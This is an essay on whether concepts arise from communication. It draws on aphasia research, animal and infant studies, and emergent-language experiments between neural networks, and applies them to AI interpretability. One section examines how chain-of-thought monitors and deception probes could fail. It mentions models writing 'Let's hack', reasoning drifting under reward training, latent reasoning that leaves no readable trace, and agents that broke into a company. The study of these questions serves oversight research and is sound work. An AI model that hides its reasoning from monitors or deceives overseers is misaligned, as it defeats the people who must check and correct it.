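The evolutionary premises can weaken the argument from human minds to machine minds. If people can read their own thoughts only because they had to share them, their success doesn't show that thought in general is readable. But the evolutionary story is disputed. Reboul argues in *Why language really is not a communication system* that language originally evolved for other purposes and that humans later used it to communicate. If so, conceptual structure may have existed before people used it for communication.

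Evidence about minds with little or no language is more useful than guesses about prehistory. If concepts come from communication, we might expect people who lose their language to lose some of their ability to reason, and creatures that never had language should show little sign of concepts.

### What people can do without language

Some people lose most of their language after a stroke or other brain damage, a condition called aphasia. In severe cases, they can neither put their thoughts into words nor understand other people's sentences. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews what such people can still do. Some can solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, plan, find their way around, work out what another person believes, and judge how objects and events are related. In an example from this research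 reported by The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown 123 followed by 321 can work out that 456 should be followed by 654.

Not everyone with aphasia does well on such tests, since a stroke can easily damage neighbouring parts of the brain too. But a few clear cases are enough to show that an adult can reason without language, as long as researchers have checked that the language really is gone. In the studies that Fedorenko and colleagues relied on, researchers tested both vocabulary and grammar to make sure the patients did not simply have trouble hearing or speaking.

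Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during a similar task without language, such as reading nonsense words. They then measure activity in those areas during other kinds of thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the areas show little activity during arithmetic, logic, demanding memory tasks and reasoning about other people's minds, and even while programmers read computer code.

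Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to study logical reasoning. They scanned healthy adults (29, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*) and tested people with severe aphasia. When the healthy adults worked out a general rule from examples, they used a brain system that handles many kinds of difficult task. When they drew conclusions from premises, they used areas outside both that system and the language system. The patients solved the puzzles as well as people without brain damage, the McGovern Institute reports, and conveyed the rules with gestures or sketches.

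These results refute the idea that adults always think in English or some other language. They count less against Nietzsche, who said that most thinking goes on without words, but they do challenge the step from communication to concepts. Someone who reverses 456 because 123 became 321 has applied one rule to new material, so they are using a reusable unit of thought. If people can do this after losing their language, the unit doesn't depend on words, at least in adults.

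The patients had lost language, but they could still communicate a rule to someone else through gestures. They had also spent decades talking before their strokes, so a supporter of the by-product view can say that their concepts formed through language and survived its loss.

#### Objections to the brain evidence

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never defined language, thought or communication. He uses "language" to mean an internal system for building structures out of symbols, which creates thoughts as well as expressing them. He also doubts that anyone can tell what language is for by looking at where the brain is active. The disagreement is partly about words. If any mental system that combines symbols counts as language, then patients who can reason logically but can't understand a sentence still have language. But his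 view doesn't support the by-product view, because a system that creates thoughts inside one mind doesn't need a listener.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is spread widely across the brain, and that experiments which subtract one condition from another and average the results miss much of it. Fedorenko and two co-authors published a reply in 2025. If Drijvers, Small and Skipper are right, quiet language areas don't prove that a person is thinking without language. The evidence from aphasia is harder to dismiss this way, because it rests on what patients can and can't do. But a patient could fail a language test and still have part of a widely spread language system.

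In a study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, scans showed that healthy people's language areas were active when they judged pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. People with severe aphasia judged the pictures just as well, so the language areas can become active during a task that doesn't require them.

Language is most likely to matter during childhood. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that teaching children or apes a word for "same" can help them solve problems about relations between things. They answer the scaffolding argument with evidence from deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, and who may spend years with almost no language. These children suffer real harm, and some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics, follow chains of causes and build a rich knowledge of the world. Many invent gestures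 to use with their families, so even they usually have someone to communicate with.

Inner speech, the product of Vygotsky's scaffolding, also seems to vary considerably between adults. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people who reported little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, both verbal tasks, than people who reported a lot. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts these results but rejects Nedergaard and Lupyan's further claim that some people have no inner speech at all.

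### Bees, babies and the concept of "same"

Giurfa and colleagues (2001), in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*, tested honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee flew past a colour at the entrance, then found sugar in the arm marked with the same colour. To test whether the bees had learned only about those particular colours, the researchers replaced them with striped patterns that the bees had never seen in the maze. The bees still tended to choose the matching arm. Bees trained with smells could also match colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule and chose the arm whose marking differed from the one at the entrance.

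Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find food, but nobody has found a dance for "same". So the bees apparently had a unit that grouped cases across two senses without needing to share it. That unit may be very simple. Cope and colleagues (2018) built a model of part of the bee brain that can solve such tasks because it responds less strongly to anything it has just encountered. A bee might therefore need only a sense of familiarity, which would still apply to new cases but is much more limited than a concept that can combine freely with others.

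Human infants provide better evidence of combination. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed short animations to infants aged 12 and 19 months. Two different objects with identical tops went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. The infants then saw which object was still behind the screen, so they could infer which one was in the cup (it was A or B, it wasn't A, so it was B). They looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Their pupils also widened when they could have made the inference.

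Infants of 12 months understand a few words, but they hardly know how to use "or" and "not". However, looking longer doesn't prove that they reasoned in this form. An infant might guess what is in the cup and revise the guess when it proves wrong. Mody and Carey (2016) tried to rule out this shortcut with older children, using two pairs of cups with one sticker hidden in each pair. When they showed that one cup was empty, the other cup in its pair was the only safe choice. Three-year-olds tended to choose it, but children of two and a half did not. Language could well be contributing by that age, although memory and attention are improving too.

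The two studies make it hard to maintain that grouping cases, or drawing inferences about them, begins with language, though neither proves that bees or infants have the same concepts as adults. Octopuses mostly live and hunt alone, so they are close to Nietzsche's solitary predator. Fedorenko and colleagues include cephalopods, the group octopuses belong to, among the animals with impressive problem-solving abilities. Solving problems doesn't require human-like concepts, but it does show that an animal can be intelligent without living in company.

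### An audience inside the head

A mind might need concepts even if it never dealt with another mind, because its own parts have to work together. *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) builds a theory of human thinking around this idea. The brain has many special-purpose systems, including some for planning movements, remembering routes and judging other people's moods. On Shea's account, a concept gives access to the information stored in these systems and can also serve as part of a thought.

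Shea describes walking into a room at a party and considering whether to join the nearest group. He sees that the encounter could be tense, so he takes a more awkward route through the room. He has to weigh a social judgment against a judgment about movement, which neither of the systems that produce these judgments could do alone. Thinking brings the two together in what Shea calls a workspace, where a person can hold several representations at once and consider how each bears on the others.

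The benefit of a common format grows quickly with the number of systems. If every pair of systems used its own private code to exchange information, ten systems would need 45 two-way arrangements. With a shared format, they would need only ten, one for each system to translate into and out of it. So the pressures that push a group of people towards shared units also exist inside a single head, even when that person isn't communicating with anyone.

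Shea's work falls on both sides of this question. His account with Frith explains conscious confidence by people's need to coordinate, while his theory of concepts explains what concepts do within a single thinker. The two positions are compatible, because sharing confidence is one use of a conscious state, and a mind could have concepts without sharing its confidence.

His theory gives the necessity view only limited support. It is about human deliberation, and he thinks other species deliberate much less or not at all. A common format also has to suit only the systems that use it. Parts of a network that learn together can adapt to one another and could settle on a code made of thousands of numbers that no person would recognise. Gurnee and colleagues report something like a workspace in Claude, but the existence of such a workspace doesn't establish what it contains.

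### What communication adds

The claim that only communication produces concepts now looks too strong, because a single mind has its own reasons to group cases, combine ideas and pass information between its parts. Communication seems to matter more for the form of human concepts, which have names and fairly definite boundaries and which people can readily report.

For example, English has one word for both grandmothers, while Swedish uses *mormor* for the mother's mother and *farmor* for the father's mother. English speakers know which grandmother they mean without having separate words. Fedorenko and colleagues describe research showing that languages balance the effort of learning and storing words against how precise the words are, and that this balance differs between languages. Someone who never spoke would have no vocabulary to keep small, so there would be less reason for their thoughts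 to group relatives in exactly these ways.

Communication also favours ideas that people can break into parts. *Communicating Compositional Patterns* found that people describe a pattern more accurately in words if it is made of simpler patterns, such as a regular wave added to a steady rise. Experiments in which people pass on invented languages show a similar preference. But the research on patterns suggests that people also break them down when they aren't communicating, for instance to predict how a pattern will continue. Fedorenko and colleagues likewise accept that language may have parts that combine because thought already had them. On this evidence, communication selects for structure that was partly there already.

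The clearest case of words changing the form of a thought comes from the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson asked Pirahã adults to match a row of objects with the same number of other objects. They did this accurately while they could see the row, even for fairly large numbers, but less accurately when they had to remember it. They evidently understood what it means for two quantities to match without having a word for either, but they lacked a way to remember an exact number once the objects were out of sight.

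A number word meets this need because it is short, definite and easy to repeat, and these qualities also make it easy to tell someone else. A machine that could keep an exact quantity in its activations would have much less use for such a label. It could have the same concept of nine as a person, in the sense that it grouped the same cases and combined the concept with the same ideas, even if nothing in its thinking worked like the word "nine" and it couldn't report the concept.

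## What does each view predict about an AI's reasoning, and why do overseers care?

Supporters of both views expect a language model to contain concepts that people recognise, so finding "spider" inside one doesn't show which view is right. They disagree more about systems that have learned less from people or have surpassed them.

To test these expectations, researchers need a way to tell whether people can understand a pattern in a network. They could show someone inputs that make the pattern strong and inputs that make it weak, let the person study them, and then ask which of two new inputs makes it stronger. If people do no better than guessing, even after a lot of teaching, the pattern's content is unreadable as far as anyone can tell. Passing the test shows only limited understanding, since someone may learn when a pattern appears without learning what it contributes to the network's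 answer.

Since a single exception can't refute the weak form of either view, the table gives the trends to expect:

| Situation | Necessity view | By-product view |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained without human language | People can recognise or learn most of the patterns the network relies on, and more of them as it gets better at its task | Patterns suit the task; matches with human concepts are patchy and don't increase with skill |
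| Agents that must communicate with each other | Agents that never communicate have equally reusable concepts; people can translate the codes that agents invent | A narrow channel makes agents think in more reusable units, though people may be unable to translate them |
| The inside of language models | People can translate most of what determines the answers, including concepts that the training text never names | Recognisable concepts follow the training text, alongside important patterns that resist translation |
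| Written reasoning under heavy reward training | The wording may become strange, but people can still work out the ideas | Wording and ideas both move away from human ones, unless something holds them in place |
| Reasoning that is never written out | Activations contain steps that people could follow in translation | Steps run together or use unfamiliar units, so translations leave out much of what determines the answer |
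| Models more capable than people | New concepts take longer to learn, but people can learn them | A growing share of the concepts stays out of reach, however good the teaching |

The by-product view's riskiest prediction is that agents that communicate will develop more reusable units than agents that work alone. If both develop equally reusable units, communication can't be what produces them.

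Changes in the wording of a model's written reasoning don't necessarily mean that its ideas have changed. In reward training, a person or a program scores the final answer, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a good score. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that this training shapes the written reasoning, or chain of thought, only indirectly, as it does the activations. They attribute the chain of thought's readability to a "natural language prior", a habit, learned earlier from text, of using words much as people do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a proof that reward training alone does not limit how far a model's language can drift, while training on example texts does. A supporter of the necessity view can accept the proof, because a private language might still express familiar ideas.

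Some researchers expect scale to close any remaining gap between human concepts and those of models more capable than people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap to widen, because people don't yet know how to do what superhuman machines can do. But people may still be able to learn what they don't yet know. The paper's own example is a set of chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that researchers taught to four grandmasters, so it fits the necessity view at least as well as theirs.

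*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts should stay familiar, because once a system can pick out dogs reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Concepts in physics are more likely to change, since people have already replaced most of the ones the ancient Greeks used. The essay also predicts unfamiliar concepts in specialised activities, where a concept may be useful only to those taking part, as "pawn" is in chess. If this is right, tests that use everyday concepts such as "dog" and "tree" will make advanced systems look more readable than they are.

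### Three explanations for a familiar concept

When researchers find a recognisable concept in a language model, it may reflect a regularity in the world that any good learner would pick up. The model may also have inherited the concept from human text. Or the model may use a great many concepts, most of them unfamiliar, and the researchers' tools may pick out only the ones people can name. All three explanations can be true of the same model. A pattern for "typical Sagittarius" almost certainly comes from text, because people born under that sign don't share a character. A pattern for "spider" could come from the world or from text, since spiders resemble one another and people write about them.

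Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, expect models' concepts to overlap heavily with human ones simply because models learn from human writing, and then from human instructions and preferences. They also doubt that interpretability tools give a fair sample of a model's concepts. Many methods start from a concept the researcher has chosen, and researchers often judge the other methods by whether people can label the results.

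The number of possible concepts makes this worry more serious. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, and there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> ways to sort those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits. Human descriptions could never cover them all. But nearly all these groupings are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only the ones a trained network uses matter. The count shows that unfamiliar concepts are possible, but not whether trained networks use any.

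A high success rate in finding human concepts can also be misleading. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts, of which people could recognise 300. A researcher looks for 100 human concepts in the model and finds 90. This experiment shows that the model has 90 per cent of the concepts the researcher looked for, but it doesn't measure the share of the model's own concepts that people could recognise, which is 30 per cent.

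Researchers can test whether a network's concepts come from the world or from human text by training it on data that people neither wrote nor labelled. If it still learns recognisable concepts, it can't have inherited them from human writing or labels. Researchers can also vary the text, for example by training one model on English and another on Swedish, which has different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother. If the two models draw a boundary between concepts differently, the difference comes from the language. If they draw it the same way, the boundary might come from the world or from something the two languages share.

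To check what the tools miss, researchers have to start with the patterns the model uses. They could choose patterns by how much they affect the model's answers, before anyone has tried to name them, and then count how many of these patterns people can learn to recognise. They could also remove every unnamed pattern and see how well the model still works. If it works almost as well as before, the tools have missed little.

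Pierucci and colleagues look for candidate alien concepts by seeking patterns that researchers can find repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that still have no stable description. A better translator might later succeed in describing such a pattern, so evidence of untranslatable concepts can only build up gradually, as serious attempts at translation keep failing.

### Olah's curve

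Each view might be right about models of a different strength. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described a curve that Olah, a pioneer of neural network interpretability, used to relate a model's strength to how easy it is to read. In his account, the simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read because they can't fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. Concepts become crisper as models approach human ability. For instance, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. Beyond human level, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

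Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that the post was "pretty accurate". When another reader asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, Olah could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort. He expected the final slope to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful once mastered but "take more and more effort to understand". This is compatible even with the strong necessity view, as long as somebody could eventually understand them. Hubinger thought readability might not fall at all if the overseer had enough help.

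The middle of the curve is more disputed. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan called the evidence from image classifiers weak, because nobody knew how the networks constructed their apparently human concepts. He added that a concept can be simple and still be hard to find in the mechanism that implements it. Neuroscientists can't recover many familiar human concepts from the wiring of the brain.

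In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said tiny image models are hard to read but tiny language models are fairly easy, so the early dip may not apply to language. Olah replied that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still thought some models become harder to understand and then easier, but he now had several possible explanations. Weaker models might memorise quirks of their training data, or pack more features into overlapping directions. He suspected overlap matters most in language models.

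*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a test like the one above on nine image models. More than 1,900 people took it, judging one unit at a time. With natural images as examples, they were right about 80 per cent of the time on every model. They did no better on bigger models or models trained on bigger datasets, and slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

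GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model Olah had used as his example of crisper concepts. The experiment is therefore evidence against concepts getting crisper beyond that model, but it doesn't test whether they got crisper between AlexNet and InceptionV1. It also tested single units, so it could have missed crisp concepts spread across many units.

### What overseers take for granted

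Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to see inside models partly because the case for worrying about AI deception is still mostly theoretical. He says people can't yet catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. To catch them, people would need to be able to translate those thoughts into concepts they can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the idea that this is possible a conjecture on which the whole field depends, and offers no argument for it. The weak version of the conjecture is that people can understand *most* of a system's important behaviour. That may not be enough for an overseer, because a plan to deceive could easily be in the part people can't understand.

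Overseers who rely on a chain of thought assume that the text is readable and faithful to the model's reasoning. Usually a second AI reads it and flags suspicious passages, so that the operator can block the response or look more closely. These passages can be explicit, and Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack". Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

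Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to write down some of its reasoning, where overseers can read it. In the standard design, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can feed a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token. If each layer carried out one step, the 61-layer DeepSeek model could take at most 61 steps in a row before it had to write a token.

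This argument guarantees that the text carries information, but not that anyone can understand it. If the by-product view is right, the text stays understandable only while the model keeps the habits it learned from human writing. Reward training could weaken those habits, and the monitor might then read every word without recognising a dangerous plan. If the model used latent reasoning, the monitor would have no trace to read directly.

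A monitor can be useful even when a model's written reasoning isn't fully faithful. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that a monitor only has to detect some property of the model, which unfaithful text can still reveal. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether AI monitors can understand text that people can't. But overseers would then have to trust the monitor's report, and the monitor would still have to express its findings in human concepts.

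A probe examines activations instead of text. To build one for deception, researchers collect cases in which a model is honest and cases in which it deceives someone, record the activations *h*, and fit a rule such as

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and a high score means "deceptive". The fitting procedure produces weights whether or not the model has anything like the human concept of deception.

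Suppose the model has two narrower concepts instead, one for contradicting a document and one for leaving out facts that would lower its score. If every lie in the probe's training data contradicts a document, the probe learns to detect contradictions. It passes further tests of the same kind but misses a report that leaves out a failed experiment. On the by-product view, mismatches like this should be common. Hewitt and colleagues propose giving a machine's version of a concept its own name, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one. Familiar labels can also hide finer distinctions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes an image classifier with several detectors for floppy ears, each sensitive to a slightly different droop.

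Probes are more likely to work if the necessity view is right, but they could still fail. A model might recognise deception in a novel without applying the concept to its own behaviour.

A model's concepts must match people's most closely when they are used to specify a goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, which needs a concept of paperclips in its model of the world. Suppose engineers find a pattern that is strong whenever a person is present, and they build an agent to protect whatever makes it strong. If the pattern stands for anything that can hold a conversation, it may agree with "person" in nearly all their tests, but the agent could still protect chatbots and neglect newborn babies. A probe that is wrong in one case out of a hundred can be useful, but an agent may seek out that case if it is the easiest way to score well.

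The match may also fail later. The essay considers an agent that learns a new way of describing the world and stops believing that human beings exist. A goal that refers to them may then lead it to do something very strange. On the by-product view, nothing in the world brings the agent's new concepts closer to human ones again. The necessity view gives engineers more reason for hope, but they would still have to pick the right concept from several similar ones and keep the goal attached to it as the agent kept learning.

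## What do systems that never learned human language do?

Researchers can study networks that learn without human writing or labels to rule out the explanation that a network inherited its concepts from people. Some of these networks exchange messages in codes that develop during training, and others work alone. Those that exchange messages can be used to test the by-product view's riskiest prediction, which is about narrow channels and reusable units.

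### A language that people passed on

Many experiments with networks build on earlier work with people. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked students to learn an "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle that was black, blue or red and moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first student in a chain studied random strings of syllables for 14 of the pictures, then named all 27. Those answers became the language for the next student, who again saw only about half of it, and so on for ten students. None of them knew the words came from another person, and they were only trying to copy what they had seen.

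Four chains of this kind each ended with two to five words. In one of them, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Students could then correctly name pictures they had never studied. But a language like this is bad for telling someone which picture you mean.

In four more chains, the researchers filtered out ambiguity. If a word had named several pictures, the next student saw it with only one of them. These chains still had between 12 and 23 words at the end. In one of them, most words came to consist of one piece each for colour, shape and motion, although nobody had tried to design this. Passing a language on made it simpler, and words with parts appeared when the language also had to distinguish the pictures.

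The students all spoke a language already, which might explain the structure they produced. Kirby and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because similar students produced different kinds of structure in the two experiments. That's a good answer about grammar. But the students could already tell colours, shapes and motions apart, so the experiment shows how words come to fit existing concepts and can't show where those concepts come from.

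### Networks that invent codes

By 2017, several research groups had reported that networks rewarded for cooperating would invent languages that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues tested how much this depended on the rules of the game the networks played in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). They used 64 imaginary objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One network, the answerer, saw an object, and a second network, the asker, had to find out two of its attributes by exchanging symbols with the answerer over two rounds. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the reward for both networks depended on the asker's final guess.

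| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on new objects | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | Private names for each object |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | Symbols change meaning with the question and the round |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | Each question symbol stands for an attribute, and each answer symbol for one of its values |

The networks scored perfectly on the objects they trained on, whatever the rules. With 64 symbols and two rounds, the answerer had 4,096 possible messages for 64 objects, so it could give every object its own name and mostly ignore the questions. This fails with a new object, because training never gave it a name. An answerer with only four symbols and no memory can't name every object this way. Its answers can't depend on which round it is in, so its answer to a question about colour has to mean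 the same thing each time.

The need to communicate therefore did not lead the networks to develop a code made of reusable parts until the researchers had removed the alternatives. But even the first code was only mildly unreadable, since anyone could decipher it with a list of the objects, where every entry would be something like "red filled triangle". The researchers had described the objects to the networks by colour, shape and style, which left little else for their messages to describe.

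Networks can also describe new cases in a code that has no clear parts. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, had one network describe objects with two to four attributes to another network, which had to reconstruct them. One of their measures of how neatly a message divides into parts is

posdis = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*I*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>; *a*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *I*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>; *b*<sub>*j*</sub>)] / *H*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>),

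where *L* is the number of symbols in a message, *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the symbol in position *j*, and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> are the attributes about which that symbol gives the most and the second most information. The score is 1 if each position is about a single attribute, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives only the colour and the second only the shape.

When the networks had trained on enough different combinations, they described new ones almost perfectly, whether or not their codes had a clear structure. In one setting, codes that were over 98 per cent accurate on new combinations had structure scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Accuracy correlated significantly with any measure of structure in only four of the 141 settings tested. One of the neater codes used three symbols for two attributes. The second and third symbols mostly gave one attribute each, and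 the first helped identify both when the others were ambiguous. Someone trying to learn this code would probably get most of it right but still make mistakes.

This result weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference that systematic thought is built from recombinable parts. A network trained only on blue triangles and red circles is behaving systematically if it can describe a blue circle, yet its messages may have no separate part for "blue". Its activations could have clearer parts, but the score doesn't measure them.

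Codes with clear parts had a different advantage in that they were easier to pass on. When the researchers kept the speaker fixed and trained a new listener from scratch, the listener learned higher-scoring codes faster, with a correlation of 0.87 for listeners of the original design. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of networks that could both speak and listen. The codes whose users agreed most on their words were also easier to learn.

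*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) used new learners to shape a code. Networks watched videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, then sent messages to another network, which had to judge which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. With two senders and the same listener throughout, 20 per cent of runs produced a code with a separate place in the message for each property. Replacing the listeners regularly raised this to 54 per cent, and with four senders it happened in all 80 runs. However, each sender's message had two places with five possible symbols in each, which is exactly what two properties at five levels require. Such limits matter because codes don't develop parts if the channel is too narrow, and networks with too much capacity can memorise, according to a review of the field in *Emergent Language as an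 Approach to Conscious AI* (2026).

The words people use often tend to be short, but networks don't reproduce this pattern by themselves. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had a speaker network name 1,000 inputs for a listener network. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time. The speaker gave the most common inputs the longest messages, which were easier for the listener to tell apart and carried no penalty for the speaker. When the researchers penalised length, the human pattern appeared. So the pattern seems to depend on the effort of speaking, not just the need to be understood.

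#### Rules in eight symbols

In most of these games, a network describes an object. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) had networks pass on a rule instead, as the people with severe aphasia did in the study by Kean and colleagues. One network sees worked examples of a rule for transforming a grid of coloured squares, such as rotating it and then changing its colours. It sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to a second network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid.

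A speaker network and a listener network were tested on three-step rules that were absent from their training. The pair solved 15.8 per cent of these cases when the speaker learned only from whether the listener succeeded, and 19.1 per cent when the listener's errors also adjusted the speaker directly. A pair that could send lists of real numbers instead of symbols solved 19.2 per cent. The invented codes generalised to new cases without naming the steps of each rule. The message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps in at most 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

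This result counts against the by-product view's prediction, because the pair with the narrow channel handled new rules no better than the pair with the wide one. The test is incomplete, since both pairs were communicating. Capone had also trained the speaker's perception separately and then frozen it, so the channel could not change how the speaker processed the examples. When the networks had to learn perception through the narrow channel, they did much worse, solving 7.7 per cent at best. The study is a single-author preprint on small networks, and it needs repeating with a network that solves the same problems alone.

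Like Kirby's first chains, Capone's speakers sometimes drifted towards sending nearly the same message whatever they saw. This happened when they met every kind of rule from the start and learned only from success, and the pair then solved just 2.3 per cent of the new rules. Starting with one-step rules prevented the drift, as did rewarding messages that depended on the examples.

Pressure to communicate is not enough to produce readable concepts, because networks can cooperate perfectly in codes with no recognisable parts. The codes that did have parts came from games that allowed few symbols, gave the answerer no memory, or kept introducing new listeners. Human speakers face similar conditions, because speech is slow, working memory is small and every child has to learn the language from the beginning. A supporter of the by-product view can reasonably say that these conditions together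 gave human concepts their form. They don't explain the content of those concepts, and in most of the games the researchers supplied the content by choosing what the networks would talk about.

### The first neuralese

The word "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), an attempt to read messages that neural networks exchanged as lists of numbers instead of symbols. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross a junction without colliding. People now also use the word for information that a single network passes to itself in its activations.

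Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so the researchers had no examples of translations to learn from. They proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. To compare a neuralese message *z* with an English phrase *z*′, they calculated

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = **E**[*D*(*P*(*x* | *z*, *y*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *z*′, *y*))],

where *x* is the speaker's situation and *y* is what the listener can see. *D* measures how far the two sets of beliefs differ, and **E** averages over the situations in which the messages might occur. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*. The researchers chose to match beliefs rather than actions because a listener can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and a translation of that kind would mislead anyone trying to understand the network.

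The method worked well when the networks were naming colours. A simulated human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's own descriptions, which suggests that the networks had found a better way to tell the colours apart and that translation preserved it. The driving game was much harder. The listener had to identify which of two situations a message came from, and was right 57 per cent of the time with translated neuralese and 77 per cent with messages from people. Random guessing would presumably be right about 50 per cent of the time. The networks managed 85 per cent, so the translations lost information.

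The dictionary may have been part of the trouble because it contained only phrases people had used while playing. A message about something people never mention would still get the closest phrase, with no warning to the reader that the fit was poor. Researchers have made little progress on this since, judging by *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which describes interpreting invented messages as a problem few people have studied extensively.

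### A network that adds by turning circles

A network that never learned human language can also learn a method that people can follow. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 0 follows 112, so 70 + 60 = 17. The networks received each number as an arbitrary label that didn't show that 17 comes after 16.

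A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too big. The network places each number on a circle instead. For a number *a*, it computes the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of one goes. It then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

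cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The result is the point you would reach by turning through the angle for *a* and then through the angle for *b*. Going past the top of the circle takes care of subtracting 113. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*),

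which is exactly 1 for the correct answer and less for all the others.

With only one circle, the correct answer would barely outscore its closest rival. When *k* = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.9985, just 0.0015 less than the correct answer. Adding the scores from a second circle with *k* = 52, where neighbouring numbers are almost opposite each other, increases the lead over the closest rival to about 0.13. The networks used several circles, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

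Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the network's weights and activations, and by removing particular frequencies to see how its answers changed. They also tracked how the method developed during training. At first, the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. The circles formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and it became good at new sums only as the memorisation faded.

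This is a strong example for the necessity view. The network had no human text to copy and nobody to communicate with, yet training replaced a table of memorised answers with an algorithm that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls "completely understandable". Researchers have since found numbers arranged on circles in language models too. But addition modulo 113 has a simple structure for a network to learn, and the researchers already knew the mathematics they needed to recognise the method. If the method had depended on mathematics that nobody had invented, the weights might well have looked like noise.

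Networks don't always learn modular addition in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, but argues that a single abstract method underlies them. *A Toy Model of Universality* found that networks trained on related tasks all used methods from one family, but that which of these methods each network learned was arbitrary.

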